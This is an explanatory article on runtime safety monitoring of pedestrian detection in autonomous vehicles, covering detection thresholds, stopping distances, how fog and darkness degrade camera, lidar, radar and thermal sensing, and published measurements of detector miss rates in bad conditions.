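# Safety monitoring of pedestrian detection in fog and low light for autonomous vehicles

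## How a car detects pedestrians and what a runtime monitor adds

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people in the data from a vehicle's sensors, early enough for the vehicle to slow down or steer around them. Driverless cars depend on it entirely. Driver assistance functions also use it, such as automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. The pedestrian detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, and it makes more mistakes in fog and darkness. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks during driving whether the car can still rely on the detector, and raises an alarm if it cannot.

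Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman give an example of a fatal mistake in their review of such monitors, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. In 2018 one of Uber's automated vehicles failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and the pedestrian died.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A car can detect pedestrians with a camera, lidar, radar and a thermal camera, though not every car carries all four. A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light reaching each point on its image sensor. Lidar sends out laser light and, in the common design, times the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar transmits radio waves a few millimetres long and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. A thermal camera measures the heat that bodies give off, which is why *Trajectory Prediction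 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) rates it highly effective for finding pedestrians in complete darkness.

The detector takes in a camera image or a lidar point cloud and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a category such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector is not necessarily right eight times out of ten when it gives a score of 0.8, even though the score looks like a probability. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

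The software then drops every box that scores below a fixed threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes across frames into tracks, each representing one person with a speed and a direction. The planner uses these tracks to predict where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, then chooses a path and a speed for the car. If the plan is to stop, the controller applies the brakes.

From the moment of detection, the car needs a stopping distance of

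d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t the time between detection and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered at undiminished speed before the brakes act, the second the distance covered while braking. With t = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the formula gives these values:

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Stopping distance |
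|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | about 9 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | about 21 m |
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 55.1 m | about 69 m |

At 50 km/h, the car can stop for the pedestrian at 40 metres with 19 metres to spare. It covers those 19 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so it can still stop in time if the detector misses her for less than that. If the detector finds her only when 15 metres remain, the car is still travelling at about 32 km/h when it reaches her.

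### Scores, thresholds and misses

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around every pedestrian in the same images. A detection usually counts as correct if the area where the two boxes overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. A pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, or false negative, and a box without a matching pedestrian is a false detection. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses, or 1 minus recall.

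All of these numbers depend on the threshold. For example, the detector might produce six boxes on a street with five pedestrians. Four boxes mark pedestrians, with scores of 0.92, 0.71, 0.44 and 0.18, and the fifth pedestrian has no box. The other two boxes mark a post (0.38) and a litter bin (0.12).

| Threshold | Pedestrians reported | Pedestrians missed | False detections | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
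| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 60% |

Raising the threshold removes the false detections of the post and the bin, but it also removes two pedestrians. Lowering it restores those two but makes the car brake for street furniture, and the detector still misses the fifth pedestrian at any threshold.

Real detectors also miss more pedestrians as the threshold rises. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on recorded camera images from 31 European cities, with almost 195,000 annotated pedestrians. It tested only the detectors, which could be used in a driverless car or a driver-assistance system. YOLOv12-S, a small, fast general-purpose detector without special training on pedestrians, missed 5.9% of them at a threshold of 0, 19.8% at 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. Over the same range, the miss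 rate of Cascade R-CNN, which was trained for pedestrians, rose only from 1.2% to 10.8%. The same threshold can therefore produce very different miss rates in different detectors, and a miss rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

Much of the research literature reports neither, and usually gives average precision instead. Precision is the share of reported boxes that mark a real object. Average precision is the average of the precision at each level of recall, taken across all thresholds from strict to lenient. In the street above, the detector finds the first three pedestrians at a precision of 1 and the fourth at 0.8, and the fifth counts as 0, so the average precision is 0.76. That figure is the same whether the car runs at a threshold of 0.1 and misses one person or at 0.5 and misses three. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, criticise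 most research on detection in bad weather for reporting average precision without stating the threshold at which the car would drive.

Average precision can also be misleading, because it can rise while a detector reports fewer objects. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), which placed everyday objects against altered backgrounds, found a slight rise of this kind for one detector on plain coloured backgrounds.

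### Why a miss is silent

A false detection appears in the detector's list as a box with a location and a score, so other software can check that location again. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) gives an example from recorded driving data in which a planner brakes hard because of one oversized box around some distant vehicles. When a second detection pass over that part of the image replaces the box with correct, smaller ones, the car keeps its speed.

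When the detector misses a pedestrian, it adds no box to its list, so there is nothing to score and no place to examine again. The planner receives the same input as it would from an empty road. In another example from *Check Your Blind Spots*, the detector misses a car parked partly in the lane, with a person at its open boot. The planner keeps its speed and slows down only after a second detector has searched that part of the image. Taylor and colleagues write that "a miss leaves no trace at run time", so the central difficulty for every monitor is inferring from other evidence that something is missing from the list.

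*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a simple baseline monitor on a lidar detector for automated driving. The monitor raised an alarm when the highest confidence score in a frame was low. It did worse than chance at separating frames with a missed object from frames without one, scoring 0.436 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The likely reason is that misses happen in crowded scenes, which nearly always contain some object that the detector finds easily. This result counts against relying on the highest score in a frame. A monitor that checked low-confidence boxes one by one might do better, provided that the detector had produced such a box for the missed person.

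It is unclear how often a missed pedestrian had a box that the threshold removed. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that YOLOv12-S misses 31.3% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.5 but only 5.9% at a threshold of 0, where every box counts. About four in five of the missed pedestrians therefore did have a box. That share is probably somewhat too high, because at a threshold of 0 the list is full of near-random boxes, and some of them will land on a pedestrian by luck. The results of Zlotnikov and colleagues point the other way. When they moved single objects onto unfamiliar natural backgrounds, misses rose by between 90% and 227% in five detectors and the total number of detections fell by 31% to 44%. Their analysis suggests that most of the missing detections had never formed as candidates. Neither experiment isolated fog or darkness, so it is safest to assume that a monitor for bad conditions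 will encounter both pedestrians with a weak box under the threshold and pedestrians with no box.

A monitor can sometimes use earlier frames to detect that a network has missed a pedestrian. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a test in which a network missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames of glare, although she was clearly visible before and after. The monitor tracked people over time and detected that someone at close range had disappeared from the network's output without leaving the monitored area. This check would not have worked if the glare had begun before she first appeared, because the monitor would have had no track of her.

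### What a runtime monitor is

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) narrowly defines a runtime monitor as one that periodically evaluates a running system and raises an alert when the system behaves in an undesirable way. Ferreira and colleagues define a safety monitor as also triggering a corrective action, and they say it should be simple because simplicity makes it reliable. They note that most studies do not investigate what the vehicle does after the alert.

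A complete monitor has three parts: the evidence it reads, a decision rule that determines whether to raise an alarm, and the car's response. The evidence can come from the driving conditions, the detections over time, the internal signals of the detector's neural network, or a second sensor or detector.

The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), designed for automated vehicles, compares the object lists of several different detection networks. A majority of the networks must confirm every object reported within a defined zone. If they disagree by more than a set tolerance, the monitor raises a safety flag and keeps the inconsistent results out of later processing. The vehicle also has degraded modes of operation, with, for example, a lower top speed. The monitor checks only objects that at least one network has reported, so it does not flag a pedestrian whom all of them miss.

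Three other safety measures resemble a monitor but cannot replace it. The first is testing before the car goes on the road. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes a demanding form of this, in which engineers look for a threshold at which the detector misses no pedestrian in the foreground of any validation image. Even if they find one, the detector may still miss pedestrians on a foggy night that the images don't cover. Tests also measure detection rates, which can't be used to determine whether the detector is failing at a given moment. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report that a standard detector found 64.3% of the people in a large set of everyday photographs at a threshold of 0.5. That rate doesn't identify the photographs in which the detector missed people. They argue that test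 accuracy alone cannot supply the evidence required by the strictest level of industrial safety standards.

A better detector leaves fewer misses for a monitor to catch, but it still gives no warning when it misses a pedestrian. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives a detection rate of over 99% as an example of what safety engineers usually expect. A detector just above that rate would still miss almost one pedestrian in a hundred.

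Cars also check their hardware for malfunctions, such as a dead pixel or a weakening laser, which fall under the safety standard ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) places hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and interference from the environment under ISO 21448. A camera in fog can pass every self-test and record the scene accurately, but a pedestrian in the image may still be too faint for the detector.

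### Where the system must work, and who is driving

A pedestrian detector only has to work within the driving system's operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, in which the system is designed to work. One feature may be meant for motorway traffic jams, another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes stating the domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. Stating it is also becoming a legal duty. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, which must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain, including weather and lighting, the law firm Sidley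 reported in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A monitor can check whether the car is still inside its domain, for instance whether the fog has become too dense. This check is enough only if the detector is dependable everywhere inside the domain. Ferreira and colleagues apply this condition to all monitors that use only the sensor input.

What an alarm can achieve depends on who is driving. A person must supervise driver assistance features at all times. The engineering body SAE (2021) counts automatic emergency braking among these features and tells users that they are driving even if their feet are off the pedals. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) specifies that in automated driving, Levels 3 to 5 on SAE's scale, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, including avoiding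 crashes. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system requests it, so an alarm can lead to a handover. At Level 4, the system must manage without a person, and the alarm can trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. The monitor may be the only remaining safeguard in a car without a supervising driver, who might otherwise notice a pedestrian the detector has missed.

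## How fog and darkness hide a pedestrian from the sensors

Fog and darkness cause detectors to miss pedestrians in two ways. The sensors record less information about the pedestrian, and what they do record looks unlike the images the detector was trained on. A better detector can compensate for the second effect, but not for information the sensors didn't record.

### Fog in a camera image

The water droplets in fog are typically 1 to 40 micrometres across, which is larger than the wavelength of visible light. Droplets of this size scatter all colours about equally (Mie scattering), so fog looks grey or white. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog and found nearly equal amounts of red, green and blue in its light. A camera would therefore gain little by switching to a single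 colour.

The droplets deflect some of the light on its way from the pedestrian to the lens. They also deflect daylight from elsewhere into the lens. The standard equation for a foggy image adds up the two effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

Here J is the brightness a point in the scene would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. The transmission t is the share of the point's light that gets through the fog. It decreases as the distance d, in metres, and the fog density β increase. Visibility V is the distance at which t falls to 5%, so V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below one kilometre.

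At a visibility of 50 metres, the extinction coefficient β is 0.06 per metre. For a pedestrian 30 metres away, the transmission t is exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. If her coat measures 60 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the wall just behind her 120 and the fog 200, the coat and the wall differ by 60 steps in clear air. In the fog they measure 177 and 187, a difference of 10. All other brightness differences at that distance, such as those that reveal the gap between her legs or the edge of her hair, also shrink to 17%. At 69 metres, the stopping distance from 100 km/h, less than 2% of the original difference remains, and the coat and the wall differ by about one step.

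The background is often much further away than the pedestrian, and on an open road the fog hides it almost entirely. The pedestrian then stands out only as much as their coat differs from the fog. A dark coat provides contrast, but a pale grey coat as bright as the fog provides none at any distance.

The exponential formula assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which used the formula to add fog to clear street scenes, calls this a strong assumption but treats the resulting images as good substitutes for real foggy ones. Real fog often drifts in banks, and a dense bank in front of a pedestrian can hide her while the rest of the street remains visible.

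### Lidar: two crossings and false echoes

Lidar brings its own light, so darkness does not affect it. Fog does, because the laser light has to cross it twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, model the echo from a solid object as its clear-air echo multiplied by exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α plays the same role as β above. At a visibility of 50 metres, these shares remain:

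| Distance | Contrast in the camera image | Lidar echo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 30 m | 17% | 3% |
| 40 m | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% |

Despite the lower percentages, lidar does not always fail before a camera does, because it needs only an echo strong enough to register, and in clear air a nearby object returns far more than that. That margin depends on the surface. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) lists a range of 120 metres for two of its lidars on a surface that reflects 80% of the light, but only 50 metres on one that reflects 10%, as dark clothing might. Echoes also weaken with the square of the distance. Combining that with the loss in fog at 50 metres' visibility gives ranges of about 26 and 17 metres, while a car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop.

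Fog droplets also reflect the lidar's light. Each returns very little, but those just in front of the sensor are so close that their combined echo can be strong. In one example that Hahner and colleagues calculated, it was stronger than the echo from a solid object 30 metres away. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo then places a point in the empty air near the car instead of on the object. In a recording from a real foggy road, false points filled the open space on the right but hardly appeared on the left, where a hill was close enough to return a strong echo. A pedestrian some distance ahead on an open road is therefore at risk of being missed, because her echo is weak and nothing close behind her returns a stronger one.

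Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars for self-driving cars in a French fog chamber containing a parked car, a traffic sign, and adult and child mannequins. The fog droplets produced a cloud of false points around the sensors. The researchers measured range by having a person carry a panel away from the lidars. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars could detect even a panel reflecting 90% of the light only to well under 25 metres, which the researchers judged too short for an emergency stop. More laser power extended the range in fog, but eye safety limits the power, and a strong pulse could overload the receiver in clear air or light fog. Newer lidars may reach further, but their light must still travel through the fog to an object and back.

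Most lidars also discard part of what they receive. They measure how the returning light varies over time but keep only the strongest one, two or three peaks as points. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the complete signal. They parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar and blew artificial fog in between. In the hardest recordings, where the fog cut the average echo from the vehicles to less than 40% of its clear-air strength, the vehicle produced the strongest peak in only 11.6% of the laser directions that should have hit it, and one of the three strongest in 34.9%. An ordinary lidar would therefore have discarded most of the echoes from a vehicle at close range, and a pedestrian is a smaller target.

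### Darkness and the shortage of photons

In daytime fog, the camera receives plenty of light, but much of it is daylight scattered by the fog. On a clear night, the camera receives very little light, though nearly all of it comes from the scene.

A camera pixel in effect counts photons, the particles of light, during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. This is photon noise. *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) points out that even an ideal sensor, with no noise of its own, would produce a noisy image in dim light. Real sensors add read noise, which *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) defines as all noise that does not vary with the incoming light. Much of it comes from the electronics that convert the collected charge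 into a number. The ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = N/√(N + σ²)

where σ is the read noise in electrons. *A Framework for the Analysis of Computational Imaging Systems with Practical Applications* (2013) took 4 electrons as typical. With σ = 5, the ratio falls as follows:

| Photons per pixel | SNR | SNR without read noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 32 |
| 100 | 9 | 10 |
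| 10 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Read noise hardly matters in daylight but halves the ratio at 10 photons. Cooling the sensor or improving its electronics can reduce read noise, according to *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026), but photon noise sets a fundamental limit for ordinary cameras. The last column therefore shows the best ratio any such sensor could achieve with the same number of photons.

Detecting a pedestrian is harder than measuring the brightness of a pixel, because the detector must measure the difference in brightness between her and the background. Suppose her coat returns 20% fewer photons than the road behind her. If a road pixel collects 10,000 photons by day, the difference is 2,000 and its noise is about 134. If the road pixel collects 100 photons at night, the difference is 20 and its noise is about 15. A single pixel is then barely enough to distinguish coat from road,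 and fine features such as hands or the edge of a sleeve can't be separated from the noise.

A pedestrian's general shape can remain detectable after noise has hidden the details, because averaging over the many pixels the pedestrian covers reduces the noise. In a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 100-degree view, a person 30 metres away is about 30 pixels tall and 10 wide, and averaging over those 300 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of about 17. At 90 metres, the same person covers only about 33 pixels, and averaging reduces the noise by a factor of less than 6.

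Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020), in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, warn that noise can dominate the images from driver assistance cameras in low light and make the safety functions less effective at night.

### Exposure, headlights, clothing and glare

A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the image. When a car turns at 20 degrees per second, the scene moves across the image from the camera described above at nearly 190 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/100 of a second blurs the scene by about 2 pixels. An exposure of 1/30 of a second, the longest possible for a camera that takes 30 images per second, blurs it by about 6 pixels, which is more than half the width of the pedestrian at 30 metres. Amplifying the signal makes the image brighter, but it adds no photons and also amplifies the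 photon noise.

Larger pixels collect more light without adding blur, but a sensor of the same size fits fewer of them, so the pedestrian covers fewer pixels.

On an unlit road, the number of photons depends mostly on the headlights. Their beams spread out, so a pedestrian at twice the distance receives about a quarter of the light. If her coat gives 400 photons per pixel at 20 metres, it gives 100 at 40 metres and 25 at 80 metres, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 19 to 9 to 3.5. Dipped headlights make the decline steeper, because they point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers. They may light a distant pedestrian's shoes and legs while her upper body stays dark.

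Clothing can matter as much as distance. Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* that dark clothes make detection at night even harder. Cloth that reflects 5% of the light returns a tenth as many photons as cloth that reflects 50%. In the example above, switching to the darker cloth at 40 metres would reduce the photon count from 100 to 10 and the ratio from 9 to 1.7. Dark cloth also contrasts less with dark asphalt. Reflective strips make a pedestrian easier to detect because they send light straight back towards the headlights.

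Oncoming headlights give the camera too much light. A pixel holds only a limited charge, and once full it no longer registers differences in brightness. *High Flux Passive Imaging with Single-Photon Sensors* (2019) models such a pixel as giving no usable measurement. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and spreads over neighbouring parts of the image, adding photons and noise but no contrast. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, it collects even fewer photons from a pedestrian beside the headlights. Many car cameras combine a short and a long exposure to reduce this problem, but the long one still blurs movement.

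### Why fog is worse at night

On a foggy night, the camera has little light and little contrast to work with, and the car's own headlights reduce the contrast further. Like a laser pulse, their light must cross the fog twice, to the pedestrian and back. Droplets in front of the car also scatter part of the beam straight back into the camera. At night, the term A in the fog equation therefore represents the car's own light instead of daylight.

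The next table shows this calculation for the pedestrian at 30 metres, whose coat is 20% darker than the road just behind her. The assumed values are a visibility of 50 metres in fog, a read noise of 5 electrons and, on the foggy night, 200 photons per pixel of scattered light from the headlights. The last two columns show the difference between coat and road divided by its noise.

| Condition | Difference in photons | Noise | Ratio in one pixel | Ratio over 300 pixels |
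|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2,000 | 134 | 15 | 258 |
| Foggy day | 331 | 140 | 2.4 | 41 |
| Clear night | 20 | 15 | 1.3 | 23 |
| Foggy night, headlights only | 0.5 | 21 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

In this example, fog alone reduces the signal-to-noise ratio about sixfold and darkness alone about elevenfold. Together they reduce it almost 600-fold, far more than the 70-fold loss expected from multiplying the two. Even averaged over the whole pedestrian, the signal is smaller than the noise, so no detector could find her reliably in that single image. Street lighting or a lighter coat would improve the ratio. Brighter headlights would help little, because they brighten the fog by the same factor as the pedestrian.

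### Radar and thermal cameras

Automotive radar works at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. That is at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens the waves. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) therefore simulates fog for a self-driving car's cameras and lidar but leaves the radar data unchanged. Radar also works as well in darkness as in daylight.

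Radar measures people poorly because a human body returns a much weaker echo than the metal of a car, and because radar separates directions only coarsely. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 8 centimetres wide, this is about 3 degrees, or 1.5 metres at a distance of 30 metres. The lidar used by Ikeda and colleagues measured in steps of 0.1 degrees, or 5 centimetres at that distance. A pedestrian standing beside a parked car can therefore merge with it into a single radar echo, most of which comes from the car.

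Movement helps radar detect a pedestrian, because radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. A person walking along the road stands out from the stationary background, but someone crossing directly in front of the car moves mostly sideways, so this measurement barely distinguishes her from a post.

Radar is immune to fog, but adding it may not improve detection much. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that already used cameras and lidar, the detector's average precision for simulated vehicles rose by only about 0.01, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog. A real radar might contribute more, because the simulated one faced only forwards and did not report echo strength. The experiment did not include pedestrians.

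Thermal cameras for pedestrian detection usually record heat radiation at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. Oncoming headlights do not dazzle them, and on a cool night a pedestrian appears as a bright figure against a dark street.

A pedestrian's contrast in a thermal image depends on temperature. After a hot day, asphalt and walls can be about as warm as skin or clothing, which makes the pedestrian hard to distinguish from them. In winter, a thick coat keeps heat in, so its outer surface may be hardly warmer than the air, leaving mainly the face and legs visible. Thermal images are also often coarse. *Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions* (Ghari, Tourani et al., 2024) lists many datasets with images about 640 pixels wide. At that width, if the camera's horizontal field of view is 40 degrees, a person 50 metres away is about 30 pixels tall.

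Fog limits thermal cameras too, because the wavelengths they detect fall within the range of droplet sizes. Haze and thin fog with very small droplets weaken thermal radiation less than they weaken visible light, but in dense fog with larger droplets, scattering and absorption can remove most of this advantage. Research has also focused more on darkness than on fog. Ghari and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on detecting pedestrians in low light, and about 48% of them tested methods on the same Korean collection of paired colour and thermal images, recorded in day and night traffic. Good results on that collection are weak evidence of how well a method works in dense fog.

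### A detector trained on clear days

The detector may miss a pedestrian even when the sensors have recorded enough detail to identify her. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights in a neural network until certain patterns of edges and shapes produce a high score for "pedestrian". Those weights suit the contrast and noise of the training images. In fog, an outline with a sixth of its usual contrast produces a weaker response in the network's first layers, and the final score may fall below the detection threshold. In the dark, noise creates false edges. Brightening the whole image or stretching its contrast only partly corrects this, because fog removes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones.

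Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) say in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets. They trained five camera detectors for automated driving on 12,424 clear daytime images containing 16,784 people. These detectors lost far more of their average precision at night than in fog. Because the night images were both darker and unlike the training images, the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed to the loss.

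Training images of real fog are hard to collect because fog cannot be scheduled and, as Mohamed and Huang point out, fewer people and vehicles are out when it comes. They had 270,000 clear images for training but only 1,140 images of real fog, which they also had to use for testing. Foggy images are also hard to label. Annotators cannot draw boxes around pedestrians they cannot see, and leaving a pedestrian unmarked in a training image trains the detector to treat such faint shapes as background. Ikeda and colleagues avoided this problem for their lidar echoes by first recording each scene without fog and using that recording to label the foggy one.

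Many researchers therefore turn clear images into foggy or dark ones, which keeps the labels correct. For fog, they estimate the distance of every pixel and apply the equation above. For darkness, *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) reduces the light to as little as 1% of its original level and then adds photon and read noise. This order matches a real camera, which adds its noise after fog or darkness has weakened the signal. Applying the fog equation to a finished photograph reduces the photograph's noise along with its contrast, so the faint pedestrian looks less noisy than she would in real fog.

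### Lost and unused information

Fog and darkness can remove information about a pedestrian from the detector's input, or the information can remain there without the detector using it. Better training can recover only the unused information. Researchers can estimate how much is unused by comparing a detector trained on clear images with one trained on foggy images. Any improvement from training on foggy images comes from information that was already in the input. The remaining loss may be permanent, or a better detector might reduce it.

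Panwar and colleagues tested camera detectors on simulated driving scenes that were identical except for the fog. A detector trained on clear images found 62% of the vehicles in clear air but only 25% at a visibility of 50 metres. The same type of detector, trained on foggy images, found 59% in that fog. Training on foggy images therefore recovered about nine tenths of the lost recall, using information that was still in the images but that the first detector had missed. The best of three methods for removing the fog from the images before detection reached only 44%. In moderate fog, with a visibility of 100 metres, the fog-trained detector had a slightly higher average precision than the original one had in clear air, probably because the fog hid distracting backgrounds.

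The result probably overstates how much training can improve pedestrian detection on real roads. The simulation contained only vehicles, which are larger than pedestrians, and it added the fog to finished images, which affects the noise as described above.

Gains were smaller in tests in real fog. Hahner and colleagues trained five lidar detectors for self-driving cars with simulated fog and tested them on recordings from dense fog that included 490 pedestrians. Compared with training on clear weather alone, this raised average precision for pedestrians at medium difficulty by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points in three detectors and lowered it by 1.0 to 1.3 points in the other two. The simulated fog may not have been realistic enough. A lidar detector also has less to recover, because many of the pedestrian's echoes never reach the sensor.

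Whether information is lost or only unused depends on which data the detector receives. A weak echo from a pedestrian may remain in the raw lidar signal even after the lidar has left it out of the point cloud. The echo is then lost to a detector that receives only the point cloud, but a detector working on the raw signal might still use it. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet reported how many such echoes software can recover. Cameras can discard information in the same way when they round their measurements to 256 brightness steps, because a difference of half a step may disappear even though the sensor measured it.

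Image filters can make a pedestrian's faint outline strong enough for a detector to recognise. Mallick and colleagues used a detector called IA-YOLO, in which a small network estimates the brightness, colour and fog in an image and then sets the strength of six filters, including ones for fog, contrast and sharpness. Such filters also amplify the noise around the outline. If the pedestrian's contrast is already smaller than the noise, the filtered image can look clearer without containing any more evidence of the pedestrian.

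The sensors recover lost information as the car gets closer, but this helps only if the car can still stop in time. At a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian seen from the car's stopping distance keeps less than 2% of her contrast if the car is travelling at 100 km/h, 28% at 50 km/h and 58% at 30 km/h. Driving more slowly therefore gives the same camera and detector much more information before the car has to brake.

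## How much detection is lost in fog and at night

In fog or darkness, a detector may report a pedestrian too late or not at all. For safety, it has to report her while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance, which is about 9 metres at 30 km/h and 21 metres at 50 km/h. Most published figures don't measure whether this happens. They come from recorded images, simulated drives and production cars braking for dummies, and each kind of test captures only part of the loss in detection.

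### Four ways detection degrades

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h and its detector reports everything that scores at least 0.5. These invented scores illustrate how the approach might go on a clear day and in four worse cases:

| | 50 m | 40 m | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Lower confidence | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
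| Late detection | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Flicker | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Complete miss | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The lower confidence score is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the car brakes as it would on a clear day. But the margin is smaller, and a darker coat or slightly thicker fog could push the score below the threshold.

Late detection leaves the car too little distance to stop. If the detector first reports the pedestrian when she is 10 metres away, the car is still travelling at about 44 km/h when it reaches her.

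Flicker means the detector detects the pedestrian in some frames but misses her in others. A tracker can bridge a short gap by estimating where she has moved. If the gaps are long or frequent, the tracker may drop her track or never confirm it, and the car may then brake late or release the brakes too early.

In a complete miss, the score stays below the threshold for the whole approach. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would end the flicker in this example and bring the late detection forward to 30 metres, in time to stop. The detector would still miss the pedestrian in the last row, and it would produce more false detections.

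### What average precision leaves out

Average precision does not account for distance or time. Suppose two cars with different detectors each make the same two drives at 50 km/h, with one pedestrian on each drive. Each detector is evaluated on 20 images, one every 5 metres from 50 metres away down to 5 on each drive. Detector A finds both pedestrians once they are within 25 metres. Detector B finds the first pedestrian in all ten images and the second in none, so each detector succeeds in 10 of its 20 images.

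Each detector finds a pedestrian in 10 of the 20 images. If neither makes a false detection, both have a recall of 50% and an average precision of 0.5. The car with detector A can stop for both pedestrians, while the car with detector B hits the second one without braking.

To tell the two apart, an evaluation has to track each pedestrian as the vehicle approaches and record the distance at which reliable detection begins. Most image datasets for training and testing detectors consist of separate stills, which can show a low score or a miss but not a late detection or flicker.

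### Losses on recorded images

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes, then tested them without further training on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from a second collection. Three were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that find all objects in a single pass. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. The fifth, DETR, uses a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to each other. The researchers tested the detectors alone, without a car.

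Converting the recall they report for people into miss rates gives this picture:

| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 55% | 61% | 66% | 61% | 75% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 46% | 54% | 59% | 52% | 68% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 45% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 41% | 47% | 52% | 44% | 61% |
| DETR | 45% | 47% | 56% | 47% | 69% |

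Every detector performed worst at night, when the miss rate rose by 19 to 24 percentage points. In fog, it rose by 2 to 10 points. Average precision for detecting people fell by 35% to 49% at night, 21% to 27% in rain, 9% to 13% in fog and 1% to 11% in snow.

The images include many distant people, who are only a few pixels tall, and each counts as much as a person at the kerb. The high miss rates on clear days therefore do not mean that these detectors would miss half the people in front of a car. The study does not break down its results by distance or state the confidence threshold behind its recall figures, so the increase in miss rate from one column to the next is more informative than the rates themselves.

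The fog results are also less certain than the night results. The fog images contain only 238 people, so the margin of error is about 6 points either way, compared with about 3 points for the 829 people in the night images. DETR's 2-point increase in fog could be chance. The study also doesn't report the visibility in its fog images. Fog with 300 metres of visibility would hardly affect the detection of a pedestrian at 20 metres, so a small average loss across the fog images is weak evidence about dense fog.

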